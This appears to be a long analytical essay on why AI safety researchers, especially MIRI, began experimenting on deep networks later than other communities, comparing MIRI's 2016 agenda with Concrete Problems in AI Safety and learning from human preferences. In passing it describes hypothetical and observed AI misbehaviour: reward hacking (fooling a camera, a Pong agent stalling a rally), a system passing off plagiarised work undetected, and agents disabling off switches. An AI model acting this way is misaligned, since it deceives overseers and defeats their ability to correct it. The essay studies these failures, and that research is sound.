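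A method called KWIK learning, short for "knows what it knows", does this in simple cases. The learner keeps a list of all the rules that fit the examples so far. It answers only when every rule on the list gives the same answer. Otherwise it asks a person, and the reply eliminates at least one rule. If the list starts with N rules and one of them is correct, the learner never makes a mistake, and

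number of questions ≤ N − 1

For the two tank rules, one question is enough. But a tiny network with 100 weights, each with ten possible values, can represent up to 10¹⁰⁰ rules, so the limit on the number of questions is useless in practice. Taylor and colleagues pointed out that efficient versions of the method existed only for simple kinds of rule and suggested extending it to neural networks. They also wanted it to work when no rule on the list was correct.

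Another problem, which they called informed oversight, arises when a person has to judge work that is easier to fake than to check. Suppose a system writes novels and a reader scores them. The system might reword an obscure novel, and even a reader much more intelligent than the system might never find out. Christiano had suggested training the system to submit, with each novel, a report listing the works it borrowed from. The training would have to reward an honest report even when it lowered the novel's score. Nobody knew what such a report should contain in general, because nobody can list in advance every way a system might cheat.

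Taylor and colleagues wanted solutions that would still work for systems far more capable than those of 2016. They had in mind guarantees such as "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes." Training a network and measuring its error rate can't establish such a guarantee, because a network with a low error rate on a thousand tests could still make a significant mistake on the next one.

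### What came of it

Taylor, who led the programme, later described its progress as slow. She had posted some ideas about the tank problem on a forum, but came to think they were probably a dead end. She listed no experiments, but said that she and her colleagues understood many of the other problems slightly better, though still vaguely.

Her main explanation was that the problems were very hard. The team had chosen them because they were important and looked as if they might be solvable. MIRI's earlier problems had come from a strong intuition that a solution existed, which she now thought was a better way to choose problems.

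The new problems were also hard to solve with theory alone. In agent foundations, a researcher could usually recognise a good answer by its mathematics. One of the new problems was how to make a system put a sandwich in a room when it could also earn its reward by fooling the camera. Taylor wasn't sure that this problem had a recognisable mathematical statement, let alone a proof that would settle it. Researchers could instead build a small system and see how it fails, but Taylor strongly preferred theory to experiment. She called this a personal bias and was unsure how far she would recommend it to the whole field.

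She also spent most of her time on other things. Around September 2016 she worked on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. Later she tried to work out why Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed, and then turned to questions of strategy. She thought these were mostly better uses of her time, but admitted that they made the official story "somewhat misleading". The programme was therefore a smaller test of a new agenda than it appears from MIRI's announcement.

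MIRI's scores are consistent with her account. In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), MIRI rated its progress in each area from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). Most of the machine-learning programme fell under error tolerance and value specification. MIRI had predicted a 3 for each in 2016, but gave itself a 1 for error tolerance and a 2 for value specification. The three areas of agent foundations scored 3, 4 and 5, all meeting or beating their predictions. However, error tolerance had also scored 1 in 2015, before the programme existed, so its low score may reflect the difficulty of the subject more than anything about machine learning.

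The team's membership changed a little. Ryan Carey, a data scientist, joined the machine-learning team in 2016, according to the Future of Life Institute (2016). By MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017), 14 months after the announcement, Taylor and LaVictoire had left.

Taylor also had some familiarity with machine learning. MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* lists her as a collaborator on a $227,212 project at Oxford to develop algorithms that learn people's preferences from data. This was in 2015, just before she joined MIRI. Unfamiliarity with the subject therefore probably isn't the whole explanation.

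Taylor was under little pressure at MIRI to run experiments. In a discussion under *MIRI update and fundraising case* (2016), a MIRI employee wrote that a non-profit outside universities and industry could choose work that didn't suit companies' need for profit or academics' need to publish. Taylor came to think that researchers shouldn't try too hard to make their work understandable to outsiders, because outsiders are worse at telling good alignment research from bad. Reviewers at a machine-learning conference might have asked her for experiments, but she didn't particularly need to satisfy them.

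In 2017 MIRI began looking for software engineers who could build and test safety ideas quickly. Its researchers had come to expect human-level AI somewhat sooner, and thought it more likely to resemble the machine learning of the time. By December its first engineers included a mathematician who had worked at Google for four years and the former lead architect of a search start-up. MIRI planned to add about ten research staff over two years, most of them engineers.

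This suggests that MIRI itself no longer thought an agenda was enough without people who could run experiments. The results are hard to judge because MIRI had decided to keep its new exploratory research private until at least late 2017, partly to avoid helping others build advanced AI sooner. It may have run experiments that it never published.

MIRI's experience suggests that new topics alone don't turn theorists into experimenters. It gives little indication of whether the team mainly lacked engineering skills, outside pressure or confidence in the approach. MIRI also kept its old method, describing the programme as theoretical when it announced it. A programme that required experiments from the start might have gone differently, even with the same three people.

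MIRI has since moved further from technical research. A reader's comment on *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* (2024) quotes MIRI as expecting that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* (2025) cites a book and work on technical governance as examples of MIRI's recent output.

### Similar problems at Google Brain and OpenAI

A month after MIRI's announcement, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published their own list in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Amodei, Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group, and John Schulman worked at OpenAI. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford and Christiano at Berkeley.

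Amodei and colleagues wrote about accidents, in which a machine-learning system does harm that its designers didn't intend. Their example was an office-cleaning robot. If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it may close its eyes, and if it is rewarded for each mess it cleans up, it may make more. A robot rewarded only for cleaning quickly may knock over a vase, and one that is still learning may try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Amodei and colleagues thought researchers could discuss these accidents without mentioning superintelligent machines, and that such extreme scenarios made the discussion needlessly speculative. They described MIRI's work as more philosophical than their own.

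Amodei and colleagues' five problems were nevertheless much like MIRI's. MIRI's blog post *New paper* matches four of them with problems on MIRI's own list, although it describes some of the matches as very rough. The main difference was that Amodei and colleagues suggested experiments.

| MIRI's problem | Closest problem in *Concrete Problems* | Suggested experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Notice when the training examples don't settle a question | Robustness to distributional change | Train a speech recogniser that knows how unsure it is about noisy or accented speech |
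| Help a person judge work that is hard to check | Scalable oversight | Train an agent to play Atari games when it rarely sees its reward |
| Pursue a goal in the world, not just in the sensor readings | Avoiding reward hacking | Let an agent distort what it sees in a simulated world, and test whether it still pursues the real goal |
| Limit side effects | Avoiding negative side effects | Have an agent move a block through a room full of vases, with a new layout each time |

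Amodei and colleagues wanted the speech recogniser's confidence to be realistic, so that when it was 70% sure of a word, it would be right about 70% of the time. They didn't require it to be accurate on difficult recordings. A student with a standard collection of speech could start work immediately and could tell whether they had improved on earlier systems. MIRI, by contrast, wanted a system that eventually makes no significant mistakes, which gives a student much less idea of where to begin.

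In its post, MIRI attributes the difference to how each group chose its problems. MIRI's older agenda started with the long-term problems that researchers understood least, because those would probably need the most work. *Concrete Problems* started with the ones that applied best to existing systems, because those were easiest to connect to other AI researchers' work. MIRI's new programme fell between the two.

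The people at MIRI knew what the others were proposing and had their own versions of the same problems, so isolation doesn't explain the difference. MIRI thanked Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt for discussions about its programme, and credited Christiano and Yudkowsky with many of the initial ideas. Taylor, Christiano and Jan Leike, who later worked with Christiano on the experiments described below, all spoke at a series of events that MIRI held in 2016.

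### Learning a goal from comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), published a year after *Concrete Problems*, reported a system that made progress on scalable oversight. Christiano and Amodei, who had worked on both papers, were by then at OpenAI, while Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg were at DeepMind.

An agent trained by reinforcement learning needs a reward, and for many tasks nobody can write a formula for one. People can recognise a good backflip, for example, but would struggle to define it in terms of a robot's joint angles. Christiano and colleagues therefore let people convey the goal by choosing between examples of the agent's behaviour.

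Their system uses deep networks for both an agent and a reward model. The agent begins by moving more or less at random in a simulated world. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The reward model scores every moment of a clip, and training adjusts the model's weights until the clips that people prefer tend to have higher total scores. Meanwhile, the agent learns to earn as much of this predicted reward as it can, and its new behaviour supplies more clips for people to compare.

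The reward model's totals have to be turned into predictions about what people will choose. If the totals for two clips are R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that a person will prefer the first is

P = e^R₁ ÷ (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

Equal totals give a probability of 50%. If R₁ = 3 and R₂ = 2, then P = 20.1 ÷ (20.1 + 7.4), or about 73%. The model's error is −log P for the choice the person made. The error is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second. A surprising choice therefore changes the model more than an expected one. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely each is to win.

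People sometimes press the wrong button, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one choice in ten was random. This assumption reduces the 73% to about 71%. They also trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models' predictions differed most, although in some tasks this worked worse than picking clips at random.

They tested the method on tasks that already had a reward formula, which they hid from the agent. On eight simulated robotics tasks, an agent trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched one that could see the real reward. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, the results were mixed. In the driving game Enduro, the agent did better than one trained on the real score with a standard method, because people gave it credit for any progress towards overtaking. In Q*bert, it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips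 of that game are confusing.

They then tried behaviours for which they had no formula. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a series of backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg. The researchers made these comparisons themselves and ran most of the tests with human feedback only once, so the results show that the method can work but not how reliably.

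When the reward model learned only from clips collected at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept the same rally going indefinitely. The reward model had been trained without any human judgments of the agent's later behaviour. Amodei and colleagues had warned about this kind of problem in general terms, but the experiment showed when it occurred and that continued human feedback helped to prevent it.

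The method doesn't solve MIRI's version of the problem. A person comparing clips can reward only what they see, so an agent that only appeared to do the task could get as much reward as one that did it. Similarly, a reader who couldn't tell that a novel was plagiarised would still prefer it to an honest but worse one. Comparing Christiano and colleagues' results with MIRI's is a little unfair, because they succeeded partly by taking on an easier problem.

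MIRI could have afforded similar work. Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari run cost about $25 for computing and $36 for five hours of labour at the American minimum wage. A thousand runs would have cost $61,000, or about 3.5% of the $1.75 million MIRI expected to spend in 2016. That excludes the salaries of people who could make the system work, who were probably much harder for MIRI to find than the computers.

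The team already worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and thanked both companies for a supportive research environment and for encouraging the collaboration. For the robotics tasks, which came from test environments that OpenAI had released, the team used a training algorithm that Schulman and others had published in 2015, and kept nearly all of its usual settings. The team could therefore concentrate on the reward model, which was the new part.

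This comparison supports explanations based on who the researchers were and where they worked. People who were used to training networks, at companies that existed partly to train them, ran the experiments within a year, while theorists at a non-profit made little progress on related problems.

### A different picture of advanced AI

The two groups also had different theoretical outlooks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of skills and workplaces. In November 2016, seven months before the experiments came out, Christiano argued that alignment researchers should concentrate on "prosaic AI". He meant human-level AI built with known techniques, such as large neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works.

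He gave prosaic AI only a "reasonable" chance, above 10%, but thought the work worthwhile for several reasons. If powerful AI arrived soon, it would be more likely to be prosaic, and alignment work would matter most because there would be little time to do it. Even if advanced AI needed a new idea, it would probably share many techniques with existing systems. Researchers could also start immediately, because most of the details they didn't yet know would make little difference.

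He supported this last point by limiting how much waiting could help. If a solution depends entirely on some unknown detail, researchers can guess the most likely possibility, which has probability p, and start work on it now. Knowing the detail in advance would make their work at most 1/p times as efficient. If p is 25%, that is a factor of four, which isn't enough to justify waiting for decades.

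Christiano knew that some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought nobody could make prosaic AI safe. He replied that it is very hard to be confident that a problem has no solution, since that means ruling out every approach anyone might think of. He added that if the pessimists were right, proving it would be valuable, because it might persuade AI researchers to build something else. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* includes among his reasons for optimism that he expects prosaic AI to be easier to align than MIRI does.

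A few months after starting the new programme, MIRI told donors in *MIRI update and fundraising case* that it was still relatively pessimistic about aligning advanced AI unless researchers developed approaches with a better theoretical basis than present-day machine learning. In the discussion below, MIRI staff described the programme as preparation for an unfavourable case, in which advanced AI comes soon and works much like deep learning. Both groups took prosaic AI seriously enough to plan for it, and they disagreed mainly about whether existing methods were a good place to start.

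Christiano's outlook gave him a reason to study trained networks, but not a plan for what to do with them. He wrote in the same essay that alignment proposals weren't ready to put into code, and that researchers would need some good ideas before they knew which experiments to run. Someone could have accepted his whole argument and continued to work only on theory. Colleagues who knew how to train agents probably helped him get from the argument to an experiment.

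Christiano's career also makes it unlikely that he got his outlook from an employer. He finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and then went to OpenAI to work on alignment (Filan 2021). He had published his views while still a student, and they may have led him to OpenAI. But he had also written *Concrete Problems* by then with people from Google Brain and OpenAI, who could have influenced him. His training was mathematical, like that of many people at MIRI, so in his case colleagues and outlook seem more important than training.

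At MIRI, theorists took up Christiano's suggestion about reports and tried to define precisely what makes a good report. At OpenAI and DeepMind, Christiano and people who trained networks for a living built a system in which a person just picks the better of two clips. Many of the ideas in both places came from him, so the difference is evidence that the setting mattered. But MIRI's researchers worked on his problems without sharing his optimism that trained networks could be a basis for safe AI, so they had less reason to train one.

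## Did theoretical outlook or the choice of subject keep AI safety researchers away?

Both did. MIRI wanted general principles that would hold for machines far more capable than any that existed, and it didn't expect experiments on the networks of the time to help much. But researchers who disagreed with MIRI about this also took years to publish an experiment, partly because many of the failures that worried them could not occur in the networks of 2013.

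### How MIRI chose its problems

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues its goals, how to specify good goals formally, and how to make the agent cooperate while its programmers correct their own mistakes. Their agenda for MIRI focused on problems that met four criteria.

| Criterion | What MIRI wanted | What it left out |
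|---|---|---|
| Tractable | Concrete problems that researchers could make progress on immediately | Most of the work of aligning a real system, which had to wait for a working design |
| Uncrowded | Problems that ordinary AI research might not solve | Program verification, which already had an active community |
| Focused | Tools for making systems aligned | Tools for making systems more intelligent |
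| Unsafe to delegate | Problems that people must solve before they can trust an AI system to help | Computer vision and language processing, which a capable automated engineer could improve |

None of these criteria assumes that deep learning would fail. Soares and Fallenstein avoided tying their work to one design because they wanted to understand problems that "almost any sufficiently advanced AI system" would face, whether it arrived in ten years or a hundred.

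Even so, the criteria exclude most experiments on networks. Szegedy and colleagues had reported adversarial examples in deep networks a year earlier, and work on the problem arguably met two of the criteria, since it was tractable and, in 2014, uncrowded. It arguably failed the other two, because a more robust image classifier would be useful to anyone building AI, and because the work was part of computer vision, which Soares and Fallenstein thought an AI system could safely do.

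Soares and Fallenstein used chess to explain the kind of description they wanted for general intelligence. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that considers every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game, then works backwards to the best choice. Nobody can build that player, because there are far too many positions, but Shannon's description shows what a practical chess program is approximating.

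One of their open problems concerns an agent whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Its programmers define diamond by how its atoms are arranged. If the agent learns quantum physics, its model of the world may no longer contain atoms in the programmers' sense, and it needs some way to identify diamond in the new model. A researcher could think about this problem in 2014, but an image classifier or a game-playing network would have been little help.

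Soares and Fallenstein argued that some theory has to come before building when mistakes can kill people, though they accepted that engineers have often built things before anyone had a theory of them. This belief about what counts as an adequate solution gave MIRI a reason to put off experiments, whatever kind of AI it expected.

### Why MIRI put little trust in tests

In October 2013 Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, discussed strategy with Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell and two Stanford researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. According to MIRI's summary (2014), Steinhardt thought that statistical methods could be very robust and that logical ones were unlikely to scale to human-level AI. Yudkowsky replied that a safe system would need a utility function that people could inspect. He didn't think it was enough to observe that a system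 had behaved well and then apply a statistical guarantee.

His objection was to how far such guarantees extend. If a system has passed n independent trials without a failure, a standard estimate of the chance that it will fail the next one is

1 ÷ (n + 2)

After 1,000 successes, the formula puts the chance of failure on the next trial at 1 in 1,002, or about 0.1%. Yudkowsky said he would trust a figure like this if the next trial was drawn from the same distribution as the others. But a system that has passed 10,000 tests in simulation faces a new situation when it acts in the real world, so the formula no longer applies. A superintelligent system would face an even greater change, especially if it could rewrite its own code.

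This didn't make Yudkowsky hostile to neural networks. According to MIRI's transcript, Amodei asked whether he would put a vision system into a safe AI if Google had trained it with statistical methods, the way it would train a neural network. Yudkowsky said he was basically happy with that if the algorithm was well understood, only learned to perceive things and made no decisions. He was much more worried about systems that choose policies or modify themselves, and about running existing algorithms on a computer the size of the moon. He therefore saw no great danger in the networks of 2013 and had little reason to study them.

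Two months later, Szegedy and colleagues showed that networks that scored well on ordinary photographs failed on nearly identical ones. Yudkowsky had described this kind of failure, in which good test results stop predicting performance once the inputs change. A safety researcher with the right skills could have looked for it to support Yudkowsky's argument, but the people who found it were trying to understand image classifiers.

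Advocates of a more experimental approach argued in 2022 that work on a new machine-learning problem should begin with a good metric. A shared metric lets researchers compare methods and notice small improvements to build on. MIRI's agenda had no such metric, so researchers could not measure whether one account of the diamond problem was slightly better than another.

In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by how much reward it earns across many environments. Soares and Fallenstein distrusted such scores because they thought the highest-scoring agents would probably be those that seized control of their own inputs, so that they always observed a high reward. This is a good argument against relying on one number, and also a prediction that researchers could test on a small scale, as OpenAI more or less did in 2016 with its boat-racing agent.

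The advocates of metrics also distrusted human evaluation, which is expensive, slow and noisy. Yet Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiment depended on human judgements. It also had a good metric, the scores hidden from the agent, though its purpose was to train an agent without one.

### A bet on other designs

More specifically, MIRI's people also kept away because they doubted anyone could make deep networks safe in time. In an online discussion some years later, a critic said that MIRI had bet heavily against deep learning and lost. A defender, who wrote about MIRI as "we", largely accepted that it had made that bet. Before the deep-learning boom, Yudkowsky hadn't predicted that neural networks would be important, and had expected other methods to reach milestones such as mastering Go. MIRI had also judged that deep learning couldn't be aligned, so it looked for approaches that could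 be.

The defender didn't accept that MIRI had lost. MIRI had expected to fail, but thought the attempt worthwhile because so much was at stake. It was as pessimistic about deep networks as before. The defender agreed that people could probably learn to align these networks with enough time, and doubted only that they would have enough.

This retrospective account overstates how firm MIRI's position was. Until 2016, the institute had no official view on whether advanced AI would resemble machine learning. But the 2013 transcript supports part of the account. Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of handing results to some AI project thirty years later and making its system safe, and that the builders would have to work with safety in mind from the start. A group that expects to need a new design learns little from testing someone else's design.

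MIRI's forecasts changed more than its methods did. In 2013 Muehlhauser already expected machine learning to reach human-level AI first. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk about MIRI's 2016 programme, took as its working assumption that future systems would probably look like more powerful versions of existing ones. Yet *2018 Update Our New Research Directions* (2018) described MIRI's aim, unchanged for many years, as resolving "fundamental confusions" about alignment and intelligence before AI became dangerous, which it called deconfusion.

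A mistaken forecast therefore explains less about why safety researchers stayed away from deep learning than people often suppose. MIRI's staff could expect machine learning to become the dominant approach to AI and still decline to experiment on it, because they thought understanding had to come first. Evidence that experiments could produce understanding might have changed their minds, even if better evidence about where AI was heading might not have.

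### The argument from the utility maximiser

A different explanation is that AI safety researchers found it hard to imagine a learned system because they thought of advanced AI as a utility maximiser. *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms*, an essay from about 2024, provides the first two steps of this argument. It concludes that the risk of human extinction is lower than many people in the field believe, so explaining the delay requires two further steps.

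1. Early writers on AI risk pictured an agent with a fixed goal, which it pursued ruthlessly from the moment someone turned it on.
2. They had hardly any other picture of how a general intelligence might work.
3. An agent of this kind needs an exact goal, so they studied how to write goals down.
4. Nobody writes a goal into a trained network, so experiments on networks seemed irrelevant.

The essay's best example is from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom imagined a programmer who gives an AI system a formal criterion of success and leaves the system to search for a program that meets it. The danger is that the system will satisfy the criterion in a disastrous way the programmer never considered. By 2024, programmers were describing what they wanted in ordinary English, and language models usually interpreted these descriptions correctly. The essay treats Bostrom's assumption as outdated,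 from a time when people could barely conceive of any other kind of advanced AI.

Bostrom also discussed other dangers, including that a system trained by reinforcement learning might tamper with its own reward. The essay acknowledges this but says that most of the book is written with the maximiser in mind, which seems fair.

The claim that early researchers had no alternative picture is weaker. Yudkowsky and Amodei discussed a trained vision system in detail in 2013, and Yudkowsky asked whether it would work like the human cortex. But they had no account of how such parts could add up to general intelligence. The essay's evidence that the parts might do so without maximising anything includes research on how small language models continue a repeated phrase, which hadn't been done in 2013. Fairness researchers had no such account either, but they didn't need one to study a loan decision.

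AI safety researchers weren't alone in assuming that a goal must be formal. Ngo (2026), who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, recalls in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* that many machine-learning researchers were puzzled by the idea of giving an AI system an instruction in plain language. They expected to specify goals with a reward function. If he is right, researchers who trained networks every day shared the assumption that supposedly kept AI safety researchers from doing so.

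Reinforcement learning is also a problem for the last step, because it produces agents that resemble utility maximisers and can be deep networks. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) drew on MIRI's agendas, among others, and recast alignment in terms of reinforcement learning. It proposed, in part, learning the reward function from people's feedback. Someone who thought mainly about maximisers could therefore have welcomed DeepMind's game-playing networks as the first crude examples.

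Thinking of AI as a maximiser probably affected which questions seemed interesting. A person who believes that the main difficulty is writing down human values will spend more time on philosophy than on image classifiers. But this view is unlikely to have prevented experiments, because people could apply it directly to trained agents, and some later did.

### Was there an experiment to run in 2013?

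A community's subject, the kind of failure it studies, is separate from its theoretical outlook. Adversarial examples and unfair decisions are failures of existing systems, so researchers could study them by testing those systems. AI safety researchers wanted to prevent failures in systems that nobody had built, and even someone enthusiastic about neural networks would have had trouble testing those.

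It depends on the failure, though. Some needed only an image classifier, while others needed abilities that networks acquired much later.

| Possible failure | What an experiment needs | When deep networks could do it |
|---|---|---|
| A system makes mistakes on inputs unlike its training examples | An image classifier | October 2012 |
| An agent exploits a flaw in its score | A network that learns to play a game | December 2013 |
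| An assistant misunderstands what people value | A network that can discuss values in plain language | 2019 at the earliest |
| A machine stops its makers from switching it off | An agent that understands it has an off switch | Not by 2018 |

The third date is approximate. Ngo's retrospective, *What just happened?* (2026), quotes Amodei as saying in 2019 that he still wanted a language model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values". It also quotes the first paper from Anthropic, which Amodei later co-founded. That paper says researchers once had an excuse for not tackling alignment directly, because highly capable general-purpose systems "were not available for investigation".

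A researcher in 2013 could have built a toy world in which an agent earns more reward by disabling its off switch. But the researcher would have had to build in both the switch and the reward for disabling it, so even with a deep network, the result would only have confirmed a calculation that anyone could do on paper.

The agent that cheats at a game is different, because the flaw can surprise its designer. Researchers had seen such surprises before deep learning. Soares and Fallenstein cite a 2002 experiment in which a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by variation and selection, had to produce an oscillator. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. MIRI used the experiment to argue that tests aren't enough, but didn't try to reproduce the effect in a neural network.

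DeepMind's first Atari results came 14 months after AlexNet and its fuller *Nature* paper came after 28 months, but AI safety researchers' first experiment came after 50. If they needed agents like DeepMind's, their choice of subject can explain 14 to 28 months of the delay, and something else must explain the other 22 to 36. But they could have studied failures on unfamiliar inputs using AlexNet itself, so the choice of subject explains none of the delay for that topic.

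Steinhardt and Amodei shared Yudkowsky's worry about AI but not his outlook, so their case helps test whether outlook kept safety researchers away from deep learning. In the 2013 conversation, they doubted several of his central claims. They thought it implausible that an AI told to maximise smiles would cover the universe with smiling faces, and they expected that people could examine the inside of a question-answering system without much difficulty. Yet Amodei didn't publish the boat-racing experiment until December 2016, more than three years later, so being more hopeful about statistical methods wasn't enough. He was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics in 2013, however, and may simply have lacked the means.

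Legg had the means to run deep learning experiments, since his colleagues at DeepMind had trained the Atari network. Yet the paper on learning from human preferences, which he co-wrote, appeared three and a half years after that network. He was also helping to lead a company, and although many of his colleagues could have done this work, few wanted to work on safety. Ngo recalls that Legg's safety team, which existed by 2018, took human-level AI much more seriously than most of DeepMind did, had trouble recruiting, and mainly hired people from outside traditional machine learning.

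A slightly different subject might have helped. In January 2014, according to notes published by MIRI (2014), Steinhardt told Muehlhauser that he would make the case for AI safety by pointing to harm from poorly engineered systems, because autonomous systems were becoming more common and people needed ways to avoid unacceptable software errors. Muehlhauser said he had once drafted something similar, called "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but some people weren't excited about it.

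That subject would have included failures that existing networks displayed. Steinhardt and Amodei returned to something like it in 2016 with *Concrete Problems*, a paper they co-wrote about accidents in machine-learning systems, and experiments followed within months. They and their co-authors still worried about advanced AI, but they had chosen problems that already had small versions, and by then some of them also worked with people who could train agents.

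MIRI's outlook helped decide its subject, since people who expect a sudden jump to superintelligence will naturally find software errors dull. But the choice of subject was the more direct cause of the delay, because it determined whether a researcher studying a trained network in 2014 had anything to measure.

### Is "late" the right word?

Ngo thinks many AI safety researchers should have kept their distance from machine learning for longer, rather than arriving earlier. He argues that ideas about alignment, such as situational awareness (a system's knowledge of what it is and its circumstances), didn't fit the concepts that machine-learning researchers used, which he calls their ontology. Translating these ideas for sceptical colleagues took a lot of work and sometimes made the ideas worse. Language models later made several of them seem obvious. Ngo calls the push to engage with machine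 learning, including his own earlier efforts, "a significant mistake".

*Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to his retrospective, quotes him as saying that the community traded clear thinking about advanced AI for "conformity to the ML ontology". But he credits machine-learning researchers with making their colleagues in AI safety more precise and more familiar with existing work, and he thinks that putting one idea about language models into machine-learning terms seems to have led to interesting experiments.

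Ngo also complains that the experiments made AI more powerful. He says training on human preferences began with simple agents, moved to language models and ended up in ChatGPT, which brought billions of dollars into the industry. Christiano disputes the importance of training on human preferences, and thinks ordinary training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect. Ngo answers that people preferred a model trained on human feedback to one more than a hundred times larger trained without it.

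If Ngo is right, safety researchers might have sped up the development of dangerous systems by taking up deep learning in 2014. But most of the harm he describes came from building large language models, which researchers didn't need in order to study game-playing programs that cheat or classifiers that make mistakes. His argument applies better to what some safety researchers did after 2018 than to a few small experiments in 2014.

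He also has a stake in the question, since he now works on agent foundations. He works on it because he hopes a theory of intelligence will help to align neural networks that other people build, whereas MIRI, as he understands it, used to want to build a safe system from its own theory. He also accepts that Christiano's forecast was right, and that AI has come much closer to human level without any fundamentally new idea about intelligence. But he thinks it was a mistake to infer that researchers no longer needed such ideas.

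Readers of his retrospective disagreed about whether researchers can develop theory so long before the machines exist. One pointed out that steam engines came more than a century before thermodynamics, and that scientists needed working engines to take measurements from. Another replied that James Watt's improved engine had depended on Joseph Black's research into heat. An early contributor to agent foundations wrote that the field was a delightful branch of mathematics with little connection to the AI systems that companies are building.

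The history of the steam engine suggests that theorists benefit from having a machine to study, though it doesn't fully support either side. MIRI had no general intelligence to examine in 2014, but it did have access to learning systems that failed in unexpected ways, and it made little use of them.

MIRI's bet hasn't succeeded so far. In a comment on *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, a reader who welcomed the institute's turn to policy agreed that researchers were very unlikely to solve the technical problem in time. The bet may still have been sensible, because a gamble with a one-in-ten chance of success can be worth taking if the prize is large enough. A small institute could also reasonably leave deep learning to the thousands of people already working on it.

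This defence applies better to MIRI than to everyone who shared its worries. By 2014, a network could already misread an altered photograph or learn to play a game for points, so researchers who cared about such failures but didn't test for them can fairly be called late. That criticism doesn't apply to work on machines that resist being switched off, because researchers could not have learned anything about them from the networks of the time.

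## Do other research communities fit the explanation, and how much can so few cases show?

Comparing three communities can't show why AI safety researchers came to deep learning later than the others, because the three differ in every way that might matter. Adding older communities to the comparison helps a little. Each one that existed before 2012 took at least three years to run its first experiment on a deep network, and AI safety falls in the middle of that group. The early work on adversarial examples looks like the exception.

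### The method of difference

In 1843 the philosopher John Stuart Mill set out a rule for finding causes, which he called the method of difference. If two cases are alike in every respect except one, and an effect occurs in only one of them, then that difference is the cause, or an indispensable part of the cause. A chemist can apply the rule by adding a substance to one of two identical flasks.

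Mill thought it absurd to reason this way about whole countries and called such arguments "parodies on experimental reasoning" (quoted by the political scientist Sekhon in *Quality Meets Quantity*). Social scientists used the method on countries anyway. In *Small N's and big conclusions*, the sociologist Lieberson (1991) listed four assumptions they had to make: a cause always produces its effect, the measurements contain no errors, the effect has only one cause, and causes don't interact.

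Comparing a few cases can isolate a cause only if causes always produce their effects, the measurements have no error, only one cause is at work, and causes don't interact. All four assumptions are doubtful here. Richard Zemel had the training to build a deep network in 2013 and worked in a department that could support it, but his fair classifier that year didn't use one. If causes always produced their effects, this case would rule out both training and workplace as causes, but they may only have raised the odds. The lag for AI safety is also measured with error, since it is 50 or 56 months depending on whether a blog post counts. Several causes may have been at work, and they probably interacted, because an experiment on AI safety needed both a worry about advanced AI and the skill to train a network.

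Sekhon also requires that each possible cause be able to occur without the others, but in these three communities they all occur together.

| | Adversarial examples in deep networks | Fairness | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Mostly people who already trained networks | Computer scientists and social scientists | Mainly mathematicians, programmers and philosophers |
| Location | Google and university deep-learning groups | Universities and machine-learning workshops | Non-profits and web forums |
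| Outlook | A solution is a network that survives an attack | A solution is a rule that any model can satisfy | A solution is a theory of idealised agents |
| Subject | Errors in existing networks | Unfair decisions by existing systems | Failures of future systems |
| First experiment on a deep network | 14 months | 37 months | 50 or 56 months |

The entries describe the early years and simplify a good deal. But in every row, the first community is closest to deep learning and the last is furthest away, so all four causes predict the order equally well. Even if each cause were either present or absent, the four could combine in 16 ways, and three communities can show at most three of them. A decisive case would be something like a group of deep-learning specialists at Google in 2013 who shared MIRI's outlook.

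Seawright, in *Beyond Mill*, explains the difficulty in terms of what would have happened otherwise. The claim that working outside machine learning delayed AI safety researchers by 56 − 14 = 42 months is correct only if they would have taken 14 months inside it, as the adversarial-examples researchers did. If their subject would have made them take 40 months even at Google, their location added 16 months and their subject added the other 26. Nobody observed how long they would have taken inside machine learning, so we can't use the subtraction to determine how much of the delay came from their location.

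Seawright tries the method on two conservative American billionaires, David Koch and John Menard. Koch has been more open about his politics, perhaps because Menard owns a chain of shops that customers could boycott. But the two men also differ in family background, home city and social circle, and any of these might explain the difference. MIRI and Google Brain are much less alike than Koch and Menard, so comparing them leaves even more possible explanations.

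Comparison is still useful. Seawright thinks it helps researchers sharpen their concepts and see how widely an explanation might apply. Mahoney (2000) points out that people who study a few cases also rank them by the degree to which a factor is present, and trace what happened inside each one. Following MIRI through its 2016 change of agenda is an example of tracing, and it holds constant many things that would vary in a comparison with Google.

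### How the cases came to be chosen

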